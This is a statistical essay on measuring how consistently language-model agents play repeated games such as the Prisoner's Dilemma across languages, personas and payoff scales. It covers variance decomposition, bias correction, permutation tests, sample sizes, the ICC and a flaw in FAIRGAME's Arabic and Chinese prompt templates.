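Suppose two models play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in English and Arabic. In each game, both agents either cooperate throughout, for a penalty of 2 per round, or defect throughout, for a penalty of 6. One model, the switcher, always gets 6 in English and 2 in Arabic. The other, the coin-flipper, gets 6 or 2 with equal probability in either language.

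Half of each model's results are 6 and half are 2, so both have a mean of 4 and a variance of 4. They therefore have the same I_V, which Proverbio and colleagues calculate from the variance of all the results. But the switcher gives the same result on every rerun of a scenario, while the coin-flipper's results vary between reruns as much as the game allows.

The law of total variance separates the two cases. If Y is the result of a game and S its scenario,

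Var(Y) = Mean_S( Var(Y | S) ) + Var_S( Mean(Y | S) ).

The first term is the average within-scenario variance, and the second is the variance of the scenarios' means.

| | Switcher | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|
| Within-scenario variance | 0 | 4 |
| Variance between the language means | 4 | 0 |
| Total variance | 4 | 4 |

The law holds because a result's difference from the overall mean is the sum of two differences: the result minus its scenario's mean, and that mean minus the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging over all results gives the law's two terms plus a cross term. The cross term is zero because the differences between a scenario's results and their mean add up to zero.

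Applying the law again splits games into rounds. In the four-round example used earlier to work out FAIRGAME's scores by hand, I_V was 4. Of this, 1.5 comes from changes between the rounds of a game, 0.25 from differences between repetitions and 2.25 from the difference between languages.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies this decomposition to question-and-answer tests, treating each question as a scenario. The decomposition also explains Miller's warning against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. For example, a model's chance of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true/false questions. At temperature zero, the model would answer each question the same way every time, which would remove the variance within questions but triple the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. Similarly, an agent that chooses A 51 per cent of the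 time in English and 49 per cent of the time in Arabic would, at temperature zero, always choose A in English and always choose B in Arabic, so a negligible effect of language would look like a complete reversal.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found a shift of this kind in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the total noise was about the same at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from variation among repeated answers to the same question at 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2.

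### How chance inflates C_I

C_I compares the average results in different languages. The coin-flipper's true average is 4 in both, so its C_I ought to be 0. But the average of K games has a variance of its own, equal to the within-scenario variance divided by K. With ten games this is 4/10 = 0.4. If one calculates the variance of L such averages by dividing by L, as C_I appears to do, its expected value is

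(L − 1)/L × (within-scenario variance)/K.

For the coin-flipper in two languages, this gives ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. An equilibrium player of the zero-sum game also has a within-scenario variance of 4, and the expected value for this player in five languages is ⅘ × 0.4 = 0.32. Both figures are before division by Z. Averaging over persona pairs makes the score vary less but does not lower its expected value.

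This could affect the published rankings. Mistral had the lowest C_I in the zero-sum game, at 0.29, and GPT-4o had 1. Suppose Z was GPT-4o's own value before normalisation, and that it was 1.1, well under the maximum of 3.84. Mistral's value before normalisation would then be 0.29 × 1.1 = 0.32, the average for a player that ignored the language and tossed a coin. Proverbio and colleagues don't report the values before normalisation, so readers can't tell how much of the 0.29 is due to chance.

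The inflation grows with the within-scenario variance, so a model that varies more between repetitions also tends to look more dependent on language. The sampling settings in the two FAIRGAME studies were unequal, so a model may score better on C_I partly because of its low temperature.

### Subtracting the chance part

The remedy is to estimate the chance part from the repetitions and subtract it:

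corrected variance between languages = S² − W/K.

S² is the variance of the language means, and W is the average within-scenario variance. Wang derives this correction for tests with many questions, but a study with two to five languages has to divide by L − 1 instead of L when calculating S². Otherwise the correction subtracts too much, and the coin-flipper's expected score in two languages would be 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The divisor for W likewise has to be K − 1.

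Take a less extreme model that plays ten games in each language with the same persona pair. It gets an average penalty of 6 in four of the English games and nine of the Arabic ones, and 2 in the rest. The means are 3.6 and 5.6, so S² = 1² + 1² = 2. The within-scenario variances are 4.27 in English and 1.60 in Arabic, which average 2.93. The corrected variance is 2 − 0.29 = 1.71, so chance accounts for an estimated 15 per cent of the original figure. (To put the result on C_I's usual scale, multiply it by (L − 1)/L, which gives 0.85 instead of 1.)

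Adding more languages or persona pairs would not remove the inflation, because each comparison has the same bias. Wang demonstrated this on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, using five answers per question. Without the correction, estimates of the variance between questions were typically off by 70 per cent, even with 2,000 questions drawn from the set.

The corrected score can be negative, and for the coin-flipper in two languages it would be negative more often than not. Replacing negative values with zero for each persona pair before averaging would bring back part of the bias. It is better to average first and read a slightly negative result as no sign of a language effect.

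### A permutation test and a bootstrap interval

The correction removes the average effect of chance, but a particular difference could still be due to chance. A permutation test examines this possibility. If language has no effect, the label "English" or "Arabic" on a game is arbitrary, and randomly reassigning the labels does not change the distribution of the difference.

1. Calculate the variance between the language means, or the difference if there are only two languages.
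2. Shuffle the language labels among the games, keeping the number of games per language the same.
3. Calculate the same quantity for the shuffled data.
4. Repeat the shuffling several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

In the example with means of 3.6 and 5.6, there are 184,756 ways to divide the 20 games into two groups of ten, and 10,582 of them give a difference of 2 points or more in either direction. The p-value is therefore 0.057, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold, even though the model's penalties differ between languages by half the largest possible amount.

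Labels should be shuffled only among games with the same persona pair and the same information about the number of rounds, since those factors also affect the results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language models in a game about avoiding a shared loss, similarly shuffles labels only within each level of risk when it compares two conditions across several levels.

The bootstrap estimates how precise a result is. It draws ten games at random, with replacement, from the ten played in English, so some games appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for Arabic, calculates the difference between the two means, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these differences form the interval, which in the example runs from about 0.4 to 3.2 points. This interval excludes zero even though the permutation test gave a p-value above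 0.05, which illustrates that bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with only ten games per language.

A bootstrap interval for C_I cannot replace the test. A variance is never negative, so the interval will usually lie above zero even if the language has no effect. Miller recommends the bootstrap for complicated estimators but considers it unnecessary for a simple average over many questions, where an ordinary standard error is enough. C_I is a complicated estimator because it is an average of variances of averages.

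### How many games a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size. Researchers commonly aim for 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. Miller's sample-size formula, simplified for the comparison of two rates, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of independent observations per language. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power. For cooperation rates of 50 and 70 per cent, this gives

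n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.21) / 0.04 ≈ 90.

| Cooperation rates to tell apart | Games per language |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 80% | 36 |
| 50% and 90% | 17 |

If each game counts as a single choice, the ten games per language in the FAIRGAME studies give only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50 and 70 per cent. Finding no significant effect of language in one scenario is therefore very weak evidence that language has no effect there.

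Five languages form ten pairs, and a researcher who tests all of them at the 5 per cent level will often find a difference by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, can correct for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on. At the strictest of these thresholds, the number of games needed rises from 90 to about 150. A permutation test of the variance across all five languages produces only one p-value, so it avoids this problem, but it doesn't identify which language is responsible.

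Each agent reacts to the history of the game, so its choices in different rounds are not independent. If ρ is the correlation between two rounds of the same game, m rounds provide as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] independent choices. Nine ten-round games would provide the 90 observations if the rounds were independent. With ρ = 0.5, each game is equivalent to about 1.8 independent choices, and the comparison needs about 50 games per language. If agents always repeat their first choice, ρ is 1 and the comparison needs 90 games per language.

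Tests and confidence intervals should also shuffle or resample whole games. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* does this because the players in a game share a history. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

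Treating translations of the same question as independent can also understate the standard error. The mathematics test MGSM contains 250 questions in several languages, 2,500 items in all. Miller calculated the standard error of a model's average score as 1.62 percentage points with the translations of each question grouped together, and 0.86 with all the items treated as independent.

Extra repetitions also help less when the aim is to describe how a model reacts to translation in general. They make the averages for English, French, Arabic, Vietnamese and Chinese more precise, but the sample still contains only five languages.

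### The intraclass correlation

The correlation ρ between rounds of one game is an example of an intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that lies between groups:

ICC = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance).

When repetitions are grouped by scenario, the switcher has an ICC of 1 and the coin-flipper has an ICC of 0. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) proposed the ICC as a standard measure of how consistently AI agents perform. Their agents answered questions, often with web search, and did not play games, so the repetitions are grouped by question. Each answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

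The researchers used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require reasoning and tool use, at three levels of difficulty. FRAMES has 824 questions that require combining information from several documents, and the researchers used a random sample of 50 questions. Most models answered every question 64 times. Another model, o4-mini, judged the answers, and a run that failed or took longer than two minutes counted as wrong.

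On GAIA, they compared GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search. The last column of the table is the probability that two runs on the same question are both right or both wrong. It can be calculated from the published figures, because for right-or-wrong answers this probability is 1 minus twice the within-question variance.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Agreement between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
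| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 84% |
| | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 89% |
| 2 (86 questions) | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 88% |
| | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 87% |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 91% |
| | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 81% |

At Level 3, GPT-5's results varied more between runs of the same question than GPT-4o's did, with a within-question variance of 0.094 against 0.044. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless interpret GPT-5's higher ICC as greater consistency. ICC is the share of total variance that comes from differences between questions. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its runs usually agreed, but the questions hardly differed and the little variance there was came mostly from occasional successes. GPT-5's ICC was higher because it found some questions much easier than others.

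On FRAMES, the ICC ranged from 0.496 for GPT-5 with search to 0.735 for GPT-4o with search. GPT-4o without search, two Claude 4.5 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 and DeepSeek had values between 0.617 and 0.713. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, 77 per cent, but was less repeatable than GPT-4o with search, with agreement rates of about 82 and 87 per cent respectively. The ICC exaggerates this gap because it also depends on how much results vary between questions. With GPT-4o's smaller within-question variance and its own between-question variance, GPT-5 would still have had an ICC of only 0.58.

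The ICC has the same weakness in games. Suppose two models both have a within-scenario variance of 0.1. The first responds strongly to personas and languages, so its between-scenario variance is 4 and its ICC is 0.98. The second plays almost the same way everywhere, so its between-scenario variance is 0.1 and its ICC is 0.5, at the border of what Mustahsan and colleagues call poor reliability. Yet the second model is as steady over repetitions as the first and more stable across languages. A model that always cooperates has no variance of either kind, so its ICC is 0/0, which is undefined.

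Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low ICC can mean the tasks differ too little, and they recommend reporting the within-question variance too. Their advice to trust a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises is harder to defend. They also propose using the ICC as a tiebreaker between agents with equal accuracy on the same questions, and it works better for this purpose. When answers are scored as right or wrong, equal accuracy means equal total variance, so the agent with the higher ICC must have the lower within-question variance.

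Their data also contain an example of the inflation that affects C_I. GPT-4o's ICC at Level 3 fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. A more specific explanation is that their formula for the between-question variance doesn't subtract the chance part. If one adds the expected chance part back for smaller numbers of runs, the ICC should be 0.40 with four runs, 0.35 with eight and 0.33 with sixteen. The reported values are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.32. (The fit is looser for two runs, with 0.48 expected and 0.43 reported.)

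### Do messages between agents reduce variation?

Letting agents talk to each other before they choose might make their play less variable. Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, tested this in the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with four small open-weight models (Gemma 2, Granite 3.3, Falcon 3 and Qwen 2.5), each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The prompt gave the payoffs without naming the game and placed it in one of six contexts, such as business or a team. In one condition, each agent sent its opponent a non-binding one-sentence message before every round. In the other, the agents saw only the history of play. The study ran 100 games at a temperature of 0.8 for each combination of model, context and condition, about as many as the sample-size calculation calls for.

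To measure stability, Lore and Heydari averaged the cooperation rate over all 200 agents in each round, drew a smooth curve through the ten averages, and calculated the typical distance between the averages and the curve. They resampled whole games 10,000 times to get intervals. Messages significantly reduced the distance in 17 of the 24 combinations of model and context and did not significantly increase it in any. The largest reduction was for Qwen in the business context, from 0.408 to 0.005. Falcon and Gemma started with low distances and changed less.

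Lore and Heydari describe this as a reduction in random drift, but their score doesn't measure differences between repetitions. If agents cooperate in every round of 50 games and defect in every round of the other 50, the average cooperation rate is 50 per cent in every round. The curve fits these averages perfectly, so the score is 0 even though the agents behaved in opposite ways in the two sets of games.

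With the temperature set to zero, all 100 games in a condition were identical, so the within-scenario variance was 0. Yet without messages, Qwen and Granite scored 0.52 in 11 of their 12 contexts. That is roughly the score to expect if all the agents switched together between cooperation and defection every round.

Many of the scores at a temperature of 0.8 are also too large to be explained by chance. Even if the two agents in a game always make the same choice, an average over 100 games typically differs from its true value by at most √(0.25/100) = 0.05. A score of 0.3 or 0.4 requires agents in different games to change their choices in the same rounds. The messages therefore mostly removed a regular zigzag shared across games. This effect is closer to what V_R is meant to measure than to consistency between repetitions.

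The effect also depended on the model and the prompt. At temperature zero, messages raised Falcon's score from 0 to 0.43 in one context. After a thorough rewording of the instructions, 12 of the 24 combinations still showed a significant reduction, but Gemma's score in the team context rose significantly. In networks of 50 agents, full-sentence messages had little effect, and one-word messages made some models' average play less smooth.

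The same data could be used to test whether messages make repetitions more alike. Lore and Heydari have released their results, so someone could calculate each game's cooperation rate and compare the variance among the 100 games with and without messages. Buscemi and colleagues also had agents exchange a message before every round in their FAIRGAME experiment on communication, which would allow a similar comparison in several languages.

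## Changing the size of the payoffs: a test with a known right answer

A change in behaviour between languages shows inconsistency only if both prompts describe the same game, and a translation can alter a game without anyone noticing. Researchers can avoid this doubt by multiplying every penalty by the same positive number. This provably leaves the game strategically unchanged, so a consistent player should cooperate equally often before and after. FAIRGAME's payoff score, S_P, has no such benchmark, because it compares two games in which cooperation is worth different amounts.

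### Why the scale should make no difference

In the conventional Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the opponent chooses A (defection) with probability q. A player's expected penalty is 6q for choosing A and 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q for choosing B, so choosing A saves 2 + 2q. Multiplying all penalties by a positive λ only changes their unit. The saving becomes λ(2 + 2q), which is still positive, so A stays dominant and the equilibria stay the same. Over ten rounds against the retaliating opponent described earlier, the totals of 20 for cooperating and 54 for defecting become 20λ and 54λ, so the threat of retaliation still favours cooperation.

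*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* notes that this argument holds only if the agent cares about nothing but the penalties in the prompt and its choices don't depend on how the numbers look. Any influence from the persona or the story of the two arrested people does not scale with the penalties. For example, a player might dislike betraying a cooperator as much as it dislikes 3 penalty points. Defecting against a cooperator in a single round saves 2λ points, so this player sensibly cooperates at λ = 1, where defection would save only 2 points, and defects at λ = 10, where it saves 20.

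So a change in behaviour proves inconsistency only if the agent does what the prompt asks and minimises its penalties. But a fixed concern of this kind would change behaviour in a recognisable way. An agent that dislikes betrayal should cooperate less as the penalties grow, and a persona should affect an agent's choices most when the penalties are small.

### A first attempt with three scales

Huynh and colleagues tested the idea in December 2025 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in English and Vietnamese, at λ = 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o became more selfish as the penalties shrank, Mistral defected more as they grew, and Claude showed no clear pattern. The researchers suspected that Claude, in Vietnamese at the smallest scale, was choosing moves to maximise its penalties.

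The mistake is easy to make. Their own paper ranks the four numbers as if they were rewards, while still treating A as defection. It also swaps the penalties for unequal choices in the matrix it prints for λ = 0.1. This is probably a misprint, but if the agents had played that version, B would have been dominant and there would have been no dilemma.

The same study added a public goods game, in which changing the multiplier r does change the incentives. Each of three players either contributes 10 to a pool or keeps it. The program multiplies the pool by r and divides it equally, so a contributor gets back 10r/3 from its own 10. Contributing therefore loses a player 6.33 at r = 1.1 but only 0.33 at r = 2.9. If all three contribute, each gains 1 at r = 1.1 and 19 at r = 2.9. A sensible player may well respond to r, and all three models contributed more when r was higher.

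They also tended to contribute more in English than in Vietnamese. The gap reached 29 percentage points with cooperative personas. Huynh and colleagues conclude that this held for all models, although they report nearly identical rates in the two languages for cooperative Mistral agents. GPT-4o had the highest cross-language inconsistency and Mistral the lowest, as in the zero-sum game of the cybersecurity study. These results rest on only six to ten runs, depending on the model.

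### Ten thousand games at ten scales

The researchers behind *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* posted a first version in January 2026. The Royal Society journal *Interface Focus* has since accepted the current version, whose games date from August and early September 2026. Five models played the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma in self-play, in FAIRGAME's five languages, with λ between 0.01 and 1,000. The largest penalty in the prompt thus ranged from 0.1 to 10,000. The design counts a selfish agent 1 with a cooperative agent 2 separately from the reverse, which makes four persona pairs:

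5 models × 10 scales × 5 languages × 4 persona pairs × 10 repetitions = 10,000 games.

All models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so unequal temperatures cannot explain the differences between them. The agents knew the number of rounds. The table shows the percentage of choices that were cooperative (B), and each figure is based on 200 games.

| λ | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 235B | Grok 4.20 |
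|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |
| 0.25 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 80.9 |
| 2 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 85.5 |
| 10 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 87.7 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
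| 1,000 | 40.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 41.1 | 86.5 |

Grok's cooperation rate varies by 63.6 points and Claude's by only 8.1, although the game is the same in every row. A permutation test that shuffled the scale labels among whole games gave a p-value of 0.0025 for Claude and 0.0005, the smallest possible with 2,000 shuffles, for the others. Claude's effect is therefore probably real but small. Its averages have a standard error of nearly 2 points, so ten of them would typically span 5 or 6 points by chance.

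When the researchers ran Gemini a second time at four of the ten scales, its cooperation rates differed from the first run by 0.2 to 3.8 points. Across all ten scales, the rates had a range of 19.0 points. The researchers also tested whether number formatting affected Gemini's choices. Printing three decimal places instead of two changed its cooperation rate by about 1 point, while going from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 9.6 points.

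Much of the effect appears in the first round, before the agents have any history to react to. Cooperation in that round varied with the payoff scale by 76 points for Grok, 37 for Gemini and 31 for GPT, but only 5 for Qwen.

### Opposite responses

GPT and Grok generally cooperated more at larger scales, and Qwen slightly less. Across the ten scales, the correlation between GPT's and Qwen's cooperation rates is −0.72, and six of the ten pairs of models have a negative correlation. Averaging the five models therefore hides much of the variation across scales. The average varies by 15.4 points, whereas the individual models vary by 24.9 points on average.

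A fixed dislike of betrayal could explain Qwen's decline, but it would produce the reverse of what GPT and Grok did. It is also hard to think of any stable preference that would make Grok cooperate 88 per cent of the time at λ = 10, 65 per cent at 100 and 87 per cent at 1,000. The results also have no close parallel in human experiments, where, according to the researchers, raising real stakes usually has modest effects that appear when the stakes are large relative to income. Here, much of the change occurs at or below λ = 1.

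The next table gives cooperation rates in each language at λ = 0.01, 1 and 1,000, in that order. Each figure comes from 40 games.

| Model | English | French | Vietnamese | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 35, 44, 46 | 65, 37, 40 | 17, 26, 23 | 53, 69, 56 | 35, 51, 36 |
| GPT | 45, 86, 76 | 75, 55, 74 | 49, 50, 63 | 24, 49, 65 | 25, 47, 49 |
| Gemini | 94, 74, 60 | 91, 78, 61 | 72, 81, 73 | 69, 70, 73 | 70, 83, 74 |
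| Qwen | 47, 42, 46 | 41, 37, 33 | 52, 45, 42 | 48, 43, 47 | 50, 40, 38 |
| Grok | 14, 88, 100 | 46, 80, 100 | 26, 99, 98 | 39, 54, 66 | 12, 84, 69 |

The same model can respond to a change in payoff size in opposite ways in two languages. Between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, GPT's cooperation rose by 41 points in English and fell by 20 in French. Across all ten scales, the gap between a model's highest and lowest average cooperation rates in one language varied from 8.3 points for Qwen in French to 85.5 for Grok in English. The smaller gaps are weak evidence that payoff size matters, since ten averages of 40 Claude games each would differ by up to about 12 points by chance.

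These figures also matter for C_I, which the 2025 studies measured at one payoff size or, for FAIRGAME's three versions, at similar sizes. At λ = 0.01, cooperation rates differ between languages by up to 51 points for GPT and 34 for Grok. At λ = 1, they differ by up to 39 points for GPT and 45 for Grok. The unit in which a researcher states the penalties can therefore change which model looks more dependent on language.

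To compare the influences of model, language and scale, the researchers split the variance among the 250 averages, one for each combination of the three. The choice of model accounts for 45.4 per cent of the variance, the scale for 5.8 and the language for 1.5. Differences in how models respond to the scale account for another 17.9 per cent, and differences in how they respond to the language for 17.0. A further 3.6 per cent comes from the scale having different effects in different languages, and the remaining 8.7 is unexplained. Language therefore matters a good deal, but its effect depends largely on the model, and no language makes models in general much more cooperative. The general effect of scale comes mostly from Grok. Without Grok, the scale's share falls to 0.9 per cent and is no longer significant.

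These shares leave out two large influences. Averaging over all repetitions removes most of the within-scenario variance before the analysis starts. The averages also combine the personas, which changed some models' behaviour more than anything else did.

### The persona reversal

A cooperative persona should produce more cooperation than a selfish one. The table gives the difference in percentage points, which is negative where the selfish agents cooperated more.

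| Model | λ = 0.01 and 0.1 | λ = 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

At the two smallest scales, where no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish. This effect reversed for Claude and Gemini between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.25. Qwen and Grok cooperated more with the selfish persona at every scale. Over the whole experiment, Qwen agents cooperated 7 per cent of the time with the cooperative persona and 80 per cent with the selfish one.

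A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did not show the reversal. It cooperated 58 points more with the cooperative persona at the two smallest scales and 68 points more at the other scales. The researchers report this model only in the supplement because its provider labels it a preview and might change it, which would prevent others from repeating the test.

They suggest that the constant parts of the prompt may affect the models more when the numbers are small. This could explain why the persona effect grows at small scales for Qwen and Grok, but not why it changes sign for Claude and Gemini. They think Qwen and Grok most likely read "cooperative" as an instruction to cooperate with the police instead of the partner.

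Another possibility is that some models treat the penalties as rewards, as Huynh and colleagues suspected of Claude 3.5 Haiku. That mistake swaps the selfish and cooperative actions.

| How the agent treats the numbers | Selfish agent chooses | Cooperative agent chooses |
|---|---|---|
| As penalties | A, which counts as defection | B, which counts as cooperation |
| As rewards | B, which counts as cooperation | A, which counts as defection |

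This would produce exactly the reversal in the data, and numbers between 0 and 1 may look more like scores than penalties. This explanation is still a guess, however. The researchers verified that the recorded penalties matched the agents' choices, but they note that this does not test whether the models understood the game. A simple check would be to ask each model which outcome it would prefer at every scale.

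### The fault in the Arabic and Chinese prompts

In two of the five languages, the prompt's wording makes this confusion more likely. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* reports that FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese templates for the Prisoner's Dilemma describe the four outcomes as penalties but then tell the agent to maximise its reward. The researchers, who include two of FAIRGAME's creators, kept this wording so that their games would match the published protocol. They describe the five language versions as distinct stimuli rather than translations of one prompt.

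The effect of scale within each language still holds despite this fault, because the goal sentence is the same at all ten scales. The effect also appears in English, French and Vietnamese, where the fault is absent. However, the fault could affect comparisons between languages. An Arabic-speaking agent might ignore the goal sentence, obey it and treat the numbers as rewards, or do one at small scales and the other at large ones. A difference between Arabic and English could therefore come from the language, from the contradiction or from both.

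This could seriously distort C_I. If a model understood all five languages equally well and always followed the goal sentence, two cooperative agents would choose B in English, French and Vietnamese, for a penalty of 2 per round, and A in Arabic and Chinese, for a penalty of 6. The variance between languages would be 3.84, the largest possible for two agents that always make the same choice, even though language itself had no effect.

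The 2025 studies probably used the faulty prompts, but this is not confirmed. The 2026 templates are byte-for-byte identical to FAIRGAME's published files, and the cybersecurity preprint of Proverbio and colleagues refers readers to FAIRGAME's repository for example templates. But that preprint prints only the English prompts, and Buscemi and colleagues do not print the Arabic or Chinese ones. The files could also have changed after the experiments of February 2025. If they did not, the native speakers who edited the translations missed the fault, which is quite possible because a sentence about maximising a reward reads normally unless the reader compares it with the payoffs.

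The cybersecurity study's most striking result is that cooperative pairs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents had their lowest penalties in English and their highest in the other four languages. The faulty goal sentence would push cooperative agents towards A, and so towards high penalties, in Arabic and Chinese, but it cannot explain the equally high penalties in French and Vietnamese. The study's C_I values for the Prisoner's Dilemma all include Arabic and Chinese, where the results are doubtful. The disclosed fault does not affect the zero-sum scores, because they come from a separate template in which the numbers are rewards.

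In the 2026 data at λ = 1, the standard deviation of the five language averages is practically the same for all three models, at 16 points for Claude, 16 for GPT and 17 for Grok. Without those two languages, leaving only English, French and Vietnamese, it is 9 for Claude, 20 for GPT and 10 for Grok, which makes GPT clearly the most dependent on language. A ranking by C_I can therefore depend on whether the faulty prompts are included. This comparison doesn't measure the fault's effect, though, because leaving out any two languages would change the figures somewhat.

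A better test would use the published results of every game, because the paper's tables combine the languages when they report the persona effect. If agents followed the faulty goal sentence, the effect should be reversed in Arabic and Chinese but not in the other languages. Repairing the two sentences and rerunning the games would settle whether agents followed the faulty wording. Some 2026 studies checked their translations in other ways.

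### Inferring strategies from ten rounds

Two agents with the same cooperation rate may follow different rules. Huynh and colleagues and the 2026 study therefore both compared each agent's choices with four well-known strategies. Always Cooperate and Always Defect ignore the opponent. Tit-for-Tat starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last choice. Win-Stay-Lose-Shift also starts by cooperating, then repeats its last choice after a good result and switches after a bad one.

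| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | B | B | B | B | B |
| Always Defect | A | A | A | A | A |
| Tit-for-Tat | B | B | A | B | A |
| Win-Stay-Lose-Shift | B | B | A | A | B |

If both agents cooperate in all ten rounds, their choices fit every strategy except Always Defect. A longer game would not help distinguish the other three unless someone defected, because they differ only after a defection. If the opponent defects once, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift both retaliate, and they do not differ until the round after that. Self-play makes the problem worse, because two copies of a cooperative model may never defect against each other.

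Both studies trained an LSTM classifier, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, on artificial games. In these games, programs followed the four strategies, with some choices flipped to imitate mistakes. Huynh and colleagues report an accuracy of about 94 per cent with 5 per cent of choices flipped. They analysed only games in which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each agent. The 2026 classifier was 98.5 per cent accurate on new games with the noise levels it was trained on, 93.6 per cent with 10 per cent of choices flipped, and 81.1 per cent with 20 per cent flipped.

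These figures measure how well the classifier recognises programs that follow one of the four strategies. A language model may follow none of them, and the classifier has no "something else" category. Filtering for high confidence does not solve this, because a classifier can assign a label with high confidence to a kind of player absent from its training data.

The 2026 study handles the problem more carefully by first checking which strategies match all ten choices exactly. If several match, the classifier picks among them. It assigns a label on its own only if none match. About 60 per cent of the agents' games, counting the sixth model, matched no strategy exactly. This was true of 94.6 per cent of the games labelled Tit-for-Tat and 97.1 per cent of those labelled Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. Claude and GPT deviated from the nearest strategy in about two rounds out of ten, the noise level at which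 the classifier's accuracy falls to 81 per cent. The researchers therefore describe the labels as resemblances.

They also measured how much agents responded to the previous round. For every model, an agent's own last choice predicted its next one better than the opponent's last choice did, although only narrowly for Claude. The gap was largest for Qwen, which was 75 percentage points more likely to cooperate after it had cooperated than after it had defected, but 10 points less likely to cooperate after its opponent had cooperated than after its opponent had defected.

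Some of this may come from combining the personas. If cooperative Qwen agents chose B 7 per cent of the time and selfish ones 80 per cent, regardless of history, an agent that had just chosen B would probably be selfish and therefore likely to choose B again. This alone would produce a gap of 54 points. Calculating the measure separately for each persona would show how much of the gap remains.

The findings on language are weaker still. In their main text, Huynh and colleagues report that Always Defect was most common in Arabic, followed by Vietnamese, and that French and Chinese agents were more cooperative. In their appendix, they report that Always Defect was most common in English and that Vietnamese agents had the most unconditional cooperation. They suggest in the main text that the patterns may reflect cultural assumptions in the training data, and in the appendix they attribute English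 defection to individualism and Vietnamese cooperation to collectivist norms. These explanations cannot both be right about Vietnamese, and they don't reconcile the two.

If these games used FAIRGAME's published templates, the faulty goal sentence could also explain the Arabic result, though the Chinese template had the same fault and the Chinese results did not show the same pattern. The 2026 study reports strategies only by model and scale and draws no conclusions about culture.

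## Is it the language or the wording? Studies of 2026

A translated prompt differs from the original in wording as well as language. Suppose an agent cooperates in 80 per cent of games when the rules are in English and in 60 per cent when they are in Arabic. If rewording the rules in English would also lower the rate to 60 per cent, the drop may be due to the wording rather than the language. Rewording an English prompt was enough to change models' decisions in the 2024 tests by Huang and colleagues and by Shrivastava and colleagues.

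A study can separate the effect of language from the effect of wording by using several wordings in each language and comparing the differences between languages with the differences between wordings. It also has to check that the translations describe the same game, because a mistake like the one in FAIRGAME's Arabic and Chinese prompts produces results that look like an effect of language. None of the studies below fully implements both controls.

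### Messages between agents in three languages

In August 2025, Buscemi and colleagues examined whether language matters more when agents talk to each other. They ran the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes with GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Games lasted one round or ten, and in half of them each agent sent a message before every round. The Prisoner's Dilemma accounted for 4,320 games.

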